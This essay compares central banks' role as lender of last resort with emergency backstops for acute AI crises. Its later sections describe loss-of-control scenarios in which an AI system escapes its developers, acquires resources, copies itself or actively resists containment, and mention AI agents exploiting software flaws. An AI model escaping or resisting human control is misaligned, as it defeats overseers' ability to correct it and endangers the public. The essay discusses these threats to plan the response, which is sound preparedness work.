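# Emergency backstops for AI crises on the model of the lender of last resort

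## What a lender of last resort is, and what an AI crisis is

A lender of last resort is an institution, usually a central bank, that lends to sound banks in a panic when nobody else will. The Bank of England grew into the role during the nineteenth century, and most central banks now play it. *Lender of Last Resort*, Humphrey's 1989 history of the idea, traces the phrase to Sir Francis Baring, who in 1797 described the Bank of England as the "dernier resort" of banks short of cash. A lender that everybody trusts may be able to end a panic by announcing that it will lend, and then have to lend little. Such a lender is a backstop, which is an emergency capacity that someone commits in advance in the hope that its existence will limit a crisis even before anyone uses it.

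Artificial intelligence (AI) has no settled equivalent of the lender of last resort. An AI system could help someone build a weapon, disable a power grid, or escape its developer's control, and the people responding might have only hours. The candidate backstops are computing power reserved for emergencies, legal authority to shut systems down, and standing response teams. Whether they could do for an AI crisis what a central bank does for a bank panic depends on why the central bank's promise to lend works, which simple arithmetic about deposits explains.

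### How a run ruins a sound bank

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends most of the money for years at a time. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) sets out the standard model of the problem this causes.

This small example is modeled on theirs. A hundred depositors have each put 1 into a bank. The bank's assets will be worth 100 if it holds them to maturity, but only 60 if it has to sell them today, because forced sellers get poor prices. The bank is sound because its assets, if held to maturity, cover what it owes. If 30 depositors ask for their money, the bank must sell half its assets to pay them. The other half will be worth 50 at maturity, so the 70 depositors who waited get about 0.71 each. If 60 depositors ask, the bank must sell everything, and the remaining 40 get nothing.

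A depositor who expects the others to stay can stay too and collect her 1. If she expects them all to run, staying leaves her with nothing, while running gives her a 60 per cent chance of reaching the counter before the money is gone, so she runs. Everyone else reasons the same way, and the bank fails although there was nothing wrong with its loans.

In the original model, depositors also have a positive reason to leave their money in the bank. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a numerical example. Again 100 people pay in 1 each. The bank's assets fetch 100 if it sells early and 200 if it waits, and 25 depositors will need their money early, though nobody yet knows which. The bank promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only those 25 do so, it sells 32 of its assets, and the remaining 68 grow to 136, or 1.813 for each of the 75 who waited. Cautious savers prefer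 this to holding the assets themselves, which would give them 2 if they could wait and 1 if they could not.

But the bank has now promised up to 128 against assets that would fetch 100 today, so it too can suffer a run. In Diamond's example, a depositor who expects more than 56.25 per cent of the others to withdraw early does better by joining them. Almost anything that everybody can see might push expectations above that level. Diamond says a newspaper story could start a run even if many readers knew it was false, because they might expect other people to act on it. He also suggests that a bank have a large lobby, so that the queue never reaches the street.

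A bank could prevent runs by promising less to depositors who withdraw early. In the example with 60, a bank that paid them only 0.60 would never have to sell more than their share, and those who waited would always get their 1. But such a bank would be of little use to anyone who might need the money soon. Diamond and Dybvig trace the vulnerability to the service that banks exist to provide, so they look for a remedy outside the deposit contract.

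### What a promise to lend changes

Suppose a central bank announces that it will lend against the bank's assets at close to what they will be worth at maturity. If 60 depositors still come to withdraw, the bank borrows 60, pays them, and keeps its assets. When the assets mature at 100, it repays the 60, ignoring interest, and has 40 left for the 40 depositors who stayed. Staying is therefore safe whatever the others do, so depositors no longer have reason to leave just because others might. If they believe the announcement, they stay at home and the central bank lends nothing.

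Diamond and Dybvig prove this result for government deposit insurance, which guarantees that depositors get what the bank promised them. They argue that a lender of last resort provides much the same service if the bank's assets are riskless. Two of their qualifications matter for other kinds of backstop. A government can make a very large promise without holding the money, because it can tax or create money later, whereas a private insurer has to keep reserves to be credible. The lender's promise is also harder to design when assets are risky. Banks will take more risk, and take it together, if the lender must rescue all of them, but if it may refuse, depositors have to guess whether it will lend, and a bad guess can itself start a run.

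Banks also had an older defence, which was to suspend withdrawals. In the model, a bank that knows exactly how many depositors will need cash can announce that it will pay only that many. The other depositors then know that enough will remain for them, and the threat alone prevents the run. A bank that does not know the number will sometimes turn away people with a real need, which was the common complaint about suspensions in the United States before deposit insurance.

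### Thornton, Bagehot and Bagehot's rule

Henry Thornton explained in *An Enquiry into the Nature and Effects of the Paper Credit of Great Britain* (1802) how one bank's failure brings down others. Ordinary people who held country banks' notes had few ways to tell a strong issuer from a weak one, so when one bank failed they ran on its neighbours as well.

Thornton also recorded an early case in which a promise of loans did more to calm a panic than the loans themselves. In the panic of 1793, Parliament offered merchants who gave proper security up to £5 million in exchequer bills, a form of government paper that they could sell for cash. Failures fell and credit began to recover before the government had delivered any bills. Merchants took less than half of the sum, and the government lost none of it. The commissioners who ran the scheme counted 332 applications and granted 238 of them.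 They reported that in several instances, knowing a loan was available had made the loan unnecessary. They were judging their own scheme, and panics sometimes end without help, but the order of events is what the theory would predict.

Seventy years later, Walter Bagehot turned the practice into a rule in *Lombard Street*, a book about the London money market. The rule, as usually stated today, is that in a panic the central bank should lend freely to sound borrowers, against good collateral, at a high rate. *Guarantor of Last Resort*, an article in the Texas Law Review, cites economic historians who point out that this exact formula is not in the book. The book does contain each part of the rule, and each has its own purpose.

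Lending freely stops a panic. Bagehot saw a panic as the belief that people will be unable to pay what they owe, and nothing confirms that belief like news that the Bank of England has refused to lend to somebody with good security. He thought such news would cross the City in half an hour. *Lombard Street* calls lending a great deal without convincing the public that more will follow "the worst of all policies", because the Bank runs down its reserve without restoring confidence.

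Requiring good collateral protects the central bank and screens out borrowers who have none to offer, so the bank need not investigate every borrower. Bagehot counted a security as good if bankers readily accepted it in ordinary times. Judging securities by their prices in a panic would have defeated the purpose, because panic made even good ones hard to sell.

The high rate works as a fine on what Bagehot called "unreasonable timidity". It deters people who would borrow only as a precaution, and so saves the reserve for those in need. He wanted the Bank to raise the rate early in the panic, before those people had borrowed.

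Humphrey adds that the lender should announce its terms well before any crisis, a condition the modern formula leaves out. Bagehot complained that the Bank of England had never done so. It lent heavily in repeated panics, including that of 1866, but some of its directors denied that it had any duty to lend, and the public could never be sure what it would do in the next one.

### Illiquid or insolvent

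The rule depends on distinguishing illiquid banks from insolvent ones. An illiquid bank has enough assets to cover its debts but cannot turn them into cash in time, whereas an insolvent bank owes more than it owns. The bank in the example, with assets worth 100 at maturity and debts of 100, is illiquid when the run begins. If its assets were going to be worth only 80 at maturity, it would be insolvent.

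Lending to the second bank harms the depositors who are slow to withdraw. Suppose the central bank lends it 50, taking the assets as collateral, and the bank uses the cash to pay the first 50 depositors in full. At maturity the central bank has first claim on the assets and takes back its 50. That leaves 30 for the other 50 depositors, or 0.60 each, whereas an orderly closure would have given everyone 0.80. Depositors who understand this have another reason to run as soon as they hear of the loan. *Guarantor of Last Resort* concludes more generally that a lender of last resort works best when depositors fear what other depositors will do, and much less well when they doubt the bank itself.

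In a panic it is very hard to tell whether a bank is insolvent or only illiquid. Whether its assets are worth 100 or 80 depends on a forecast about loans that will mature years from now, and the market prices that would normally help are the fire-sale prices of the panic. The bank's managers will insist that it is sound, whether or not it is. Thornton noticed that every large firm in distress pleads the public interest, "however indifferent or even ruinous" its affairs. The bank's condition also changes while the lender investigates, since an illiquid bank that has to sell assets worth 100 for 60 soon becomes insolvent.

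Bagehot worried little about this because he thought the unsound were "a feeble minority" whom the Bank could refuse without making the panic worse. Later evidence seems to contradict him. *Guarantor of Last Resort* reports that runs and banking crises usually start when depositors have good reason to worry about their banks, even if fear of what other depositors will do then makes the run larger. A lender will often act too late if it waits for proof that a bank is sound, but lending without that proof will sometimes mean rescuing an unsound bank.

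### What counts as an acute AI crisis

An acute AI crisis is an event in which AI systems cause or threaten severe harm and a delay of even hours or days in responding matters. The definition leaves out harms that build up over years, such as lost jobs or biased decisions, however serious, because an emergency capacity can do little about them.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes two clear cases of an AI crisis. In one, a malicious user learns from an AI system how to build a weapon of mass destruction. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside what its developer or operator intended and can direct; in the paper's version, the system escapes its creators, acquires resources and copies itself. A third case, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also recognises,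 is a sophisticated cyberattack, such as AI agents breaking into the systems that run hospitals or the electricity supply.

Zhang and colleagues reserve the word "catastrophe" for events on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Governments have begun to treat AI incidents similarly. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and a California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

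A backstop suits only some loss-of-control scenarios. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts these scenarios by severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. "Deviation" is the mildest category, with damage that falls short of a national emergency. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, but not impossible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction, which would leave nobody to respond. An emergency capacity has its best chance in bounded cases and in events that would become strict if nobody interrupted them.

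### Three capacities and three tests

Reserved compute is computing capacity that responders can claim at once for emergency work, either because it is kept idle or because contracts let them take it over from other users. They might use it to analyse an attack or to run AI systems that find and repair the weaknesses under attack. It resembles the Bank of England's reserve, except that a government cannot quickly create more chips as it can money. In Diamond and Dybvig's terms, its holder is like the private insurer, who can keep promises only up to the amount held in reserve.

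Shutdown authority is the legal power to order an operator to slow, suspend or turn off an AI system. The closest equivalent in banking is suspending withdrawals, and both measures also cut off people who really need the service.

Response teams are groups of specialists with assigned roles, access and training who can work out what is happening in a crisis and coordinate the response. They would have to judge whether the operator could fix the fault if given time or whether the system itself is unsafe to run, much as a lender of last resort has to judge whether a bank is illiquid or insolvent.

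The tests for each of these capacities are speed, legal authority and moral hazard. Speed means that help arrives while it can still change the outcome, and that time can be as short as Bagehot's half an hour. Legal authority means that the people who must act already have the power to do so. The Bank of England did not fully have this power. An Act of 1844 limited the notes it could issue, and the government had to suspend the limit in each of the three panics that followed.

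Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Thomson Hankey, a director of the Bank of England, objected to Bagehot's whole doctrine on these grounds. He called it the most mischievous ever broached in the monetary world, because it led bankers to expect that they could tie up their own money and rely on the Bank's. An AI company that counts on a public response team might likewise spend less on containing its own systems. Thornton recommended giving enough relief, soon enough, to protect everyone else, but not so much or so promptly that careless bankers escape the consequences. He admitted that a central bank would often find this balance hard to keep. It may be even harder in an AI crisis, where slow relief could amount to no relief, so the designer of a backstop may have to find another way to penalize carelessness.

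## Have backstops stopped panics? The evidence of 1866, 1914 and 1930

Nobody knows how many merchants would have failed in 1793 without the offer of exchequer bills, and most evidence on backstops has this problem. A lender may get credit for a recovery that was already coming. Lenders also tend to lend most where the trouble is worst, which can make their help look useless. The panics of 1866, 1914 and 1930 are worth studying closely because detailed records survive and the 1930 panic has a comparison group.

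### The Bank of England in 1866

Overend, Gurney and Co. was the most prominent of London's discount houses. These firms bought bills of exchange, the short-term IOUs that merchants used to pay for goods. They funded the purchases with deposits that banks could recall at any moment, so they could suffer runs just as banks could. For years Overend could raise cash by selling ("discounting") its bills to the Bank of England. According to Flandreau and Ugolini's *Where It All Began* (2011), the Bank decided in 1858 that the discount houses were relying on it too heavily and closed the facility to them, except at fixed times of the year and in special emergencies.

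Overend retaliated in 1860 by organising a sudden withdrawal of notes from the Bank, but this failed to change the policy. Bank Underground's *Unto us a lender of last resort is born* (2016), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests that the policy also made discount houses hold larger reserves, which cut Overend's profits and may have pushed it into riskier lending. Overend soon tied up much of its money in railway securities and at one point owned two small fleets of ships.

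Depositors ran on Overend on 9 May 1866, and the firm asked the Bank for £400,000. *The politics of last resort lending and the Overend & Gurney crisis* (Schneider, 2021) describes how three bankers, one of them a former governor of the Bank, went through the firm's books and found the business "rotten beyond redemption". The Bank refused the loan, explaining in public that it could not help one such firm without helping all of them. Insolvency may not have been its only reason for refusing, because the Bank's archive has no record of the examination and Overend was its largest rival in the discount business. Overend stopped payment at about half past three on the afternoon of 10 May, owing £18.7 million.

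On 11 May the Bank lent more than £4 million, ten times what Overend had asked for, and its reserve fell by almost £3 million. The government then let it issue notes beyond the legal limit, the Bank's lending rate reached 10 per cent, and the panic began to subside.

Anson, Bholat and colleagues (2017), in *The Bank of England as lender of last resort*, transcribed 2,842 transactions from the Bank's ledgers for March to June 1866. About a fifth of the borrowers took four-fifths of the money, but no single firm took more than 5.5 per cent of the discounts. The largest borrower was a rival discount house to Overend, followed by two banks. The Bank had refused to help Overend, but it still lent to other discount houses. Flandreau and Ugolini compared May 1866 with May 1865 and found that the discount houses and the main financial firms came to the Bank only in the crisis.

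The lending was safe as well as large. The Bank rejected only about 4 per cent of bills by value in 1866, compared with about 10 per cent in the panic of 1847. About 1 per cent of its bills were paid late, and its half-yearly profit was nearly 38 per cent higher than a year earlier. Each bill was signed by both the merchant who owed the money and the firm selling the bill, so the Bank could recover its money even if the seller failed. Some borrowers did fail, including Agra and Masterman's Bank, which had received £750,000 in advances (loans against securities, rather than purchases of bills), more than any other borrower.

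The Bank may have done some of the checking beforehand. Anson and colleagues found an October 1857 entry in the diary of Bonamy Dobree, the Bank's deputy governor. A London banker had brought in a parcel of bills and asked whether the Bank would lend against them if needed. Dobree and the head of the discount office looked through the parcel and said it would. The ledgers show advances of £194,000 over the next two weeks. This is a single case from an earlier panic, but it shows how a lender can decide what counts as good collateral before it has to do so in a hurry.

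The effect of this lending is hard to measure. By July, around 200 companies were in the hands of the courts. The number might have been far higher without the Bank, but its ledgers don't show which borrowers would have failed without loans. They are also incomplete, since the Bank did about half of its discounting that year through branches whose ledgers no longer exist. The loans, the higher rate and the government's permission all came within days of one another, so nobody can separate their effects.

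The crisis of 1866 also did not test a promise made in advance. Anson and colleagues support Bagehot's complaint that the Bank had announced no policy, and Schneider shows that its governors avoided committing themselves afterwards, partly to discourage the reliance on the Bank that Hankey objected to. Even so, the Bank lent much less in the crises of 1878 and 1890, perhaps because people had learned to expect its help and so had less reason to panic. But each of those crises centred on a single institution, which may also explain the difference.

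### Emergency currency in 1914

The closest precedent for a reserve prepared in advance is the Aldrich-Vreeland Act, which the US Congress passed in May 1908 in response to the panic of 1907. The United States had no central bank at the time, the Treasury could not stop the severe panic, and the banker J. P. Morgan had to organise a private rescue. The act allowed national banks (those with a federal charter) to issue extra banknotes in an emergency, backed by assets such as company debt and warehouse receipts. A bank could give these notes to depositors who wanted cash, but could not count them towards its legal reserves.

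New York's banks formed the first association under the Act within two months, but no emergency notes were issued for six years. *Protocols issuances and redemptions emergency currency*, a history of the notes, attributes this to the lack of a serious crisis and to a tax that made the notes unattractive in ordinary times. Like Bagehot's high rate, the tax discouraged banks from using the backstop when they didn't need it.

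Congress regarded the Act as an experiment and set it to expire on 30 June 1914. It lasted longer only because the new central bank, created by the Federal Reserve Act of December 1913, would take time to set up, and Congress extended the emergency currency by a year to cover the gap. Europe went to war about a month after the original expiry date, and the Richmond Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, calls the extension prescient.

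*The Great Financial Crisis of 1914* (Silber 2007) describes two simultaneous threats. Americans might drain cash from their banks, while Europeans were selling American securities and taking the proceeds home in gold. The Federal Reserve was not yet operating, and William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, used a separate instrument against each threat. *United States* (Fulmer 2022), a study of the emergency currency, recounts that McAdoo pressed for the New York Stock Exchange to close, which stopped foreigners from selling, and at the start of August authorised banks to issue emergency notes. Banks issued about $386 million, less than a quarter of the legal ceiling of more than $1.5 billion. The high ceiling probably helped, since nobody had to hurry for fear that the notes would run out.

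In *Liquidity provision during the crisis of 1914*, Jacobson and Tallman give equal weight to the notes and to clearing house loan certificates, a form of credit that New York's banks used to settle debts among themselves, which let them keep their cash for depositors. They conclude that the two together supported deposits and kept vulnerable markets from sliding into a full panic. They also point out that closing the stock exchange, itself an emergency measure, had exposed the financial system to a shortage of cash.

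The episode is encouraging for preparing a backstop in advance, because a law that had gone unused for six years worked within days. It is weaker evidence that the backstop caused the good outcome, because every part of the country had access to the notes, which leaves no untreated group for comparison. The natural comparison is with 1907, when there was no emergency currency and the panic was disastrous. According to the Richmond Fed, the danger in 1914 was if anything greater, because European gold had flowed in to relieve the 1907 panic but was flowing out in 1914. This suggests that the notes helped, but the authorities had also closed the stock exchange in 1914, so the notes may not explain the whole difference.

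### Mississippi in 1930

The Federal Reserve's organisers drew a district border across the middle of Mississippi. Banks in the south of the state came under the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, and those in the north under the St. Louis Fed. Richardson and Troost (2009), in *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression*, recognised this as a natural experiment.

The Atlanta Fed followed Bagehot's rule. The St. Louis Fed believed that credit should shrink when business shrank, so in a panic it lent sparingly and required banks to hand over $2 of their most liquid assets for every $1 of cash. Both policies were older than the Depression and had little to do with conditions in Mississippi. On both sides of the district border, the farms grew cotton, the banks were small, and the same state examiners inspected them.

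On 19 December 1930 the state closed three banks, one of them because of embezzlement. The next day a larger bank was turned over to the authorities after its president died suspiciously. Within a week runs had spread across the state and 49 banks had closed. The Atlanta Fed rushed cash to banks under pressure and lent heavily to the larger ones, encouraging them to lend to the small country banks that depended on them. Its lending had already risen by as much as 40 per cent after a big finance house failed in Tennessee that November, while the St. Louis Fed's lending fell over the same weeks.

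| Mississippi | Atlanta's half | St. Louis's half |
|---|---|---|
| Banks suspending, July 1929 to June 1930 | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Banks suspending, July 1930 to June 1931 (the panic) | 14.2% | 39.5% |
| Banks suspending, July 1931 to June 1932 | 14.9% | 11.8% |
| Fall in number of wholesale firms, 1929 to 1933 | 18.1% | 34.7% |
| Fall in wholesale sales, 1929 to 1933 | 57.7% | 65.9% |

Banks in Atlanta's half were doing slightly worse before the panic, so a stronger start does not explain their survival. In July 1931 St. Louis changed its policy and began to lend more like Atlanta, and the gap between the two halves disappeared. Any other explanation would have to involve something that affected only the northern half of the state for about ten weeks.

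Richardson and Troost looked for such an explanation, but the gap remained when they compared only banks near the border or only banks older than the Federal Reserve, which could not have chosen their locations because of its policies. They also found no sign that managers or deposits had moved south for a more willing lender. In their statistical model, the panic raised the average bank's risk of failure by roughly 36 percentage points, and Atlanta's lending removed most of that increase.

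Examiners also judged that 37 of the 67 banks that suspended in the northern half during the panic had good assets, compared with 3 of 12 in the southern half. So St. Louis had let many apparently sound banks close, while most of those that closed despite Atlanta's lending had real problems. Evidence that distinguishes illiquidity from insolvency is rarely this direct, although 12 banks is a small number.

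The effect on business is less certain. Wholesale trade shrank less in Atlanta's half, and at county level each dollar of lending lost to bank failures during the panic was associated with about $4 less wholesale trade a year. Lending lost to failures at other times showed no clear link with trade. But counties did not lose their banks at random, and those that lost most may have been heading for a worse slump in ways the census figures do not capture.

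Mississippi was a poor farming state and may not be representative of other places. Jalil (2012), in *Monetary Intervention Really Did Mitigate Banking Panics During the Great Depression*, repeated the comparison in counties along the whole border of the Atlanta district and found that Atlanta's policies reduced suspensions by 32 to 48 per cent. The raw difference in Mississippi during the panic was 64 per cent, so the state may have been an unusually favourable case, but the result also holds outside it.

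The Mississippi experiment cannot establish the value of promising to lend. St. Louis had never advertised its reluctance to lend, and Richardson and Troost think the public may not have known that the two policies differed. If so, the banks in Atlanta's district survived because they received cash, not because their depositors felt safe in advance. Atlanta's loans were repaid at a profit, and its credibility may have kept the cost down, but that is conjecture. The Federal Reserve's 2020 facilities are a better place to look for the effect of an announcement.

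### Twenty-two rescues of single firms

More recent experience seems to point the other way. *Ad Hoc Emergency Liquidity Programs in the 21st Century* (2025), by Kelly, Arnold and colleagues, surveys 22 cases since 2000 in which the authorities improvised emergency lending for one institution they considered too important to the financial system to neglect. The lending alone did not stop the run in any of these cases. Every firm also needed its balance sheet restructured, usually with further official help such as new capital or a guarantee of its debts.

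In several cases the authorities offered enough to cover everything creditors could withdraw in the short term, but the withdrawals continued until the authorities did something more. The simple model of a run doesn't predict this, because in that model a depositor who is sure of being paid has no reason to leave. Kelly and colleagues explain it by distinguishing solvency from viability, meaning a firm's ability to carry on as a business. A bank can have more assets than debts and still not be viable, perhaps because it has lost its main customers or an important licence. Knowing they could withdraw their money tomorrow doesn't give its customers a reason to stay. Conversely, a bank that is insolvent on paper may be viable if everyone expects the state to put in capital.

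On this view, an emergency loan to a single firm is meant to keep it open for the days or weeks that the authorities need to arrange a merger or find new capital, and they should not lend unless they are prepared to do one or the other. Kelly and colleagues would also drop the high interest rate, since it uses up a weak firm's money faster, and impose the penalties later as part of the restructuring.

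The survey gives good grounds for doubting that cash alone will rescue a firm once the authorities have had to improvise a loan, but it does not show that emergency lending fails in general. Authorities improvise only when a firm's usual sources of cash, including any standing facility, have proved insufficient, so a firm that borrowed for a week under ordinary arrangements and recovered would not be among the 22. The survey also has no comparison group of similar firms that received no loan, so it cannot show how much worse things would have been without the loans. It provides much less evidence about lending to a whole market.

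### Why the evidence conflicts less than it seems to

In the Mississippi study, most banks were in trouble because of a general panic, and many that closed had sound assets. The survey covers firms that were in trouble because of doubts about them in particular. London in 1866 had both kinds of firm. A loan of £400,000 would hardly have saved Overend if its examiners were right, and £750,000 did not save Agra and Masterman's, but the firms that brought good bills to the Bank mostly survived.

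Only the Mississippi study, with Jalil's extension of it, gives strong causal evidence, and it supports a fairly confident conclusion that prompt lending in a general panic keeps sound banks open. The evidence from 1914 makes it plausible that a dormant power can work at short notice if it has not expired. These episodes give the least support to the most attractive claim for a backstop, that people who trust it will not panic. Nobody had made the public a clear promise in 1866 or 1930, and in 1914 the banks actually issued the notes.

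For an AI backstop, the most useful part of this record is probably the difference between a market panic and an insolvent firm. Emergency lending worked where the borrower lacked only cash, which the lender could supply. Spare computing power or a team of specialists might likewise rescue a hospital network whose defences are sound but overwhelmed. If the fault lies in the AI system itself, the same help may only delay the damage, and somebody will still have to repair or withdraw the system.

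## Which AI crises a backstop could stop

A backstop's designer must first decide which crises it is for. A central bank's promise to lend can end a bank run because of how runs cause damage, but many AI crises cause damage in other ways.

### When a promise of help is enough

*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) gives a simple model of when fear alone can make a bank fail. The bank holds cash and loans, and it owes depositors more than it has in cash. If withdrawals exceed the cash, a receiver takes over and gets less for the loans than the bank would have.

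Suppose a bank has deposits of 100, holds 20 in cash and has lent 90. It can pay everyone in the end if the loans bring in at least 80, or 0.89 for each 1 lent. If receivership destroys a quarter of the loans' value, a depositor can safely ignore a run only if the loans would otherwise have brought in at least 1.19 for each 1 lent. Below 0.89 the bank fails whatever its depositors do, and above 1.19 they have no reason to run. Between those figures it survives if they stay and fails if they all leave.

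A lender can shrink this danger zone. If the bank can borrow 90 per cent of what its loans will be worth, the upper limit falls from 1.19 to 0.99. If it can borrow their full value, the zone disappears. For a bank with deposits D, cash C and loans L that can borrow a share λ of the loans' value, the zone runs from (D − C)/L to (D − C)/(λL). The lower limit does not depend on λ, so lending cannot rescue a bank below it.

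A promise of help can therefore end a crisis if the harm comes from people's fear of what others will do, the helper can supply what is missing, and the underlying position is sound. The promise also has to be public. Diamond notes that stopping a run means convincing every depositor that it will stop, and making sure each knows that the others are convinced.

Requiring soundness rules out more cases than one might expect. Correia and colleagues found that American banks that failed over a period of about 160 years were almost always weak beforehand. Creditors recovered only about 75 per cent of what failed banks owed them, even where there had been a run. Liberty Street Economics (2024), the New York Fed's research blog, reports that the same researchers could rule out a run as a plausible cause of more than 80 per cent of failures before federal deposit insurance began.

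This need not contradict the Mississippi evidence, because the Great Depression is the one period in which examiners often blamed runs. Strong banks that suffered runs at other times usually survived by borrowing from other banks, raising capital or suspending withdrawals. Depositors also tend to fear for banks that really are weak. *Coordination failures and the lender of last resort* (Rochet and Vives, 2002) defends Bagehot with a model in which depositors run once a bank's prospects fall below a cut-off, and some banks just below the cut-off are still solvent. So even in finance, a promise alone can stop only a minority of crises, and there is little reason to expect a larger share in AI.

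### Six crises

The table applies the three conditions to six possible AI crises. The judgements are rough, and several depend on details that responders might not know at the time.

| Crisis | Does fear of what others will do cause the harm? | Can a backstop supply what is missing? | Is the underlying position sound? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush for defensive capacity after many software flaws come to light | Partly | Computing power, yes; skilled people, only slowly | Yes, once someone repairs the flaws | Could calm the rush, but the repairs still have to happen |
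| Sudden loss of a model that hospitals or banks depend on | Partly, in the rush for substitutes | Yes, if a tested substitute is ready | Yes, unless the model itself is faulty | Best case for a backstop |
| Developers who will not pause because rivals may not | Yes | Only by proving that rivals have paused | Depends on whether a joint pause suits everyone | Needs a verified joint pause |
| Loss of control | No | Partly | No | Needs an emergency service |
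| Theft of model weights | No | No | No | Needs prevention, then defence against misuse |
| AI-assisted attack | Only in the aftermath | Yes | Often | Needs an emergency service |

### Software flaws and lost models

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos could find and exploit software flaws at unheard-of speed. *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) reports that many businesses mobilised at once. Companies can still take weeks or months to patch a flaw. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to make repairs.

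Some of this resembles a bank run. A firm that expects its rivals to hire the available specialists does better to hire early, and perhaps to hire more than it needs. One project's repair can also endanger others. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves users who have not yet patched less time to do so. Rushed patching may also do damage. Hendrix and Faler link it to a week of outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, among others. A firm might take more care if it trusted that it would get help the following week.

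But the flaws are real, and people who can deal with them are the scarcest resource. In *Myths in R2Land*, the developer pancake (2026) describes receiving one email with 372 reports of flaws in radare2, a hobby project that one person maintains. None of the reports looked false, and the project's rules call for fixing known flaws within 24 hours. Mozilla needed more than 100 developers and about two months to make 271 fixes to its Firefox browser.

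More computing power would not necessarily relieve them. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026), the lead developer of curl, a program with billions of installations, says that AI-generated reports are easy to produce but take hours or days each to assess. The fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the problem. AI can write fixes too, but half of them failed in the research discussed in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026). In this crisis, a backstop that held only chips would mostly add to the work waiting for people.

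The sudden loss of a widely used model more closely resembles a bank run. Suppose 100 hospitals rely on a model that goes offline, and a second provider can take only 40. Thirty hospitals need a substitute that day, while the other 70 could manage for a week with older methods. If the 70 trust that there will be room later, they wait, and the 30 get what they need. If they expect a rush, all 100 apply at once, and some of the 30 may be among the 60 turned away. A guarantee of later capacity gives the 70 a reason to wait, as a central bank's promise to lend does for depositors.

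The guarantee does not help the 30, who need a working service within hours. Whether the same model should be restored also depends on why it went offline. If the provider has gone bankrupt or lost a data centre, anyone with a copy of the model and enough chips can run it safely. If the provider withdrew it because it was giving dangerous advice, running it elsewhere would be like lending to an insolvent bank. The hospitals would instead need a different model that they had tested beforehand.

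Having several suppliers is little protection if all of them build on the same model. Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee warn in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) that a single fault in a shared foundation model would affect every AI agent built on it at once. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows a remedy from banking, the "living will", which is a bank's plan for its own orderly closure. Preparing a similar plan for shutting down a dangerous model would show in advance who depends on it.

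### Developers who will not pause

Fear of what others will do is clearest among developers. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. This is usually a chronic problem, but it would become acute if a developer found a dangerous fault and had only days to decide whether to stop.

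It is less clear that the situation has the structure of a run. Suppose two developers each get 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue, and a developer that pauses alone gets 0. If continuing alone is worth 2, each prefers to pause once it is confident that the other will, so it needs only reassurance, like a depositor. If continuing alone is worth 4, because a lead is most valuable when the other developer has paused, each prefers to continue whatever the other does, and reassurance makes no difference. To get both to pause, somebody would have to change the payoffs, for example by penalising a developer that continues.

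Nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to the truth, and the answer probably depends on how dangerous the developers think the next system is. In either case, reserved compute is the wrong kind of help. A way to stop all developers together, and to prove that they have stopped, might work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls this an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. It argues that governments should build it before there is any agreement to use it. Like a national bank holiday, a joint halt would spare each participant the disadvantage of stopping first.

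Barnett and Scher also describe a world in which countries slow one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. The threat alone could be enough so, like a backstop, it might work without being used. But it depends on rivals being able to see each other's progress and reach each other's facilities, and Barnett and Scher doubt that this would last. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes a gentler measure, requirements that tighten automatically when AI capabilities surge. If that worked, it would slow the race before anyone had to call an emergency halt.

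### Loss of control, theft and attack

A central bank's assurances cannot fix a malfunctioning AI system, and a system outside human control is unsound almost by definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidents from cases in which a system actively resists control. An accident might begin with many AI agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow. This partly resembles a panic, because the harm comes from the interaction. Automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall steeply, could interrupt the interaction and allow a quick restart.

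If a system resists, responders need to escalate their measures, and Gruetzemacher would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Otherwise, lifting the restrictions would leave them facing the same threat again. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if the system has gained control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

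A backstop can do even less about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission, and emergency help can't make them secret again. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments strengthen the protection of weights in advance. After a theft, the useful response is to prepare potential targets for what the thief might do, so the problem becomes one of AI-assisted attack.

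In an attack, an outsider causes the harm, but the victim may be sound and only overwhelmed. A backstop can then supply what the victim lacks. Fear matters mainly after the attack, when depositors might, for example, run on a bank that attackers had taken offline. The central bank already has a remedy for such runs.

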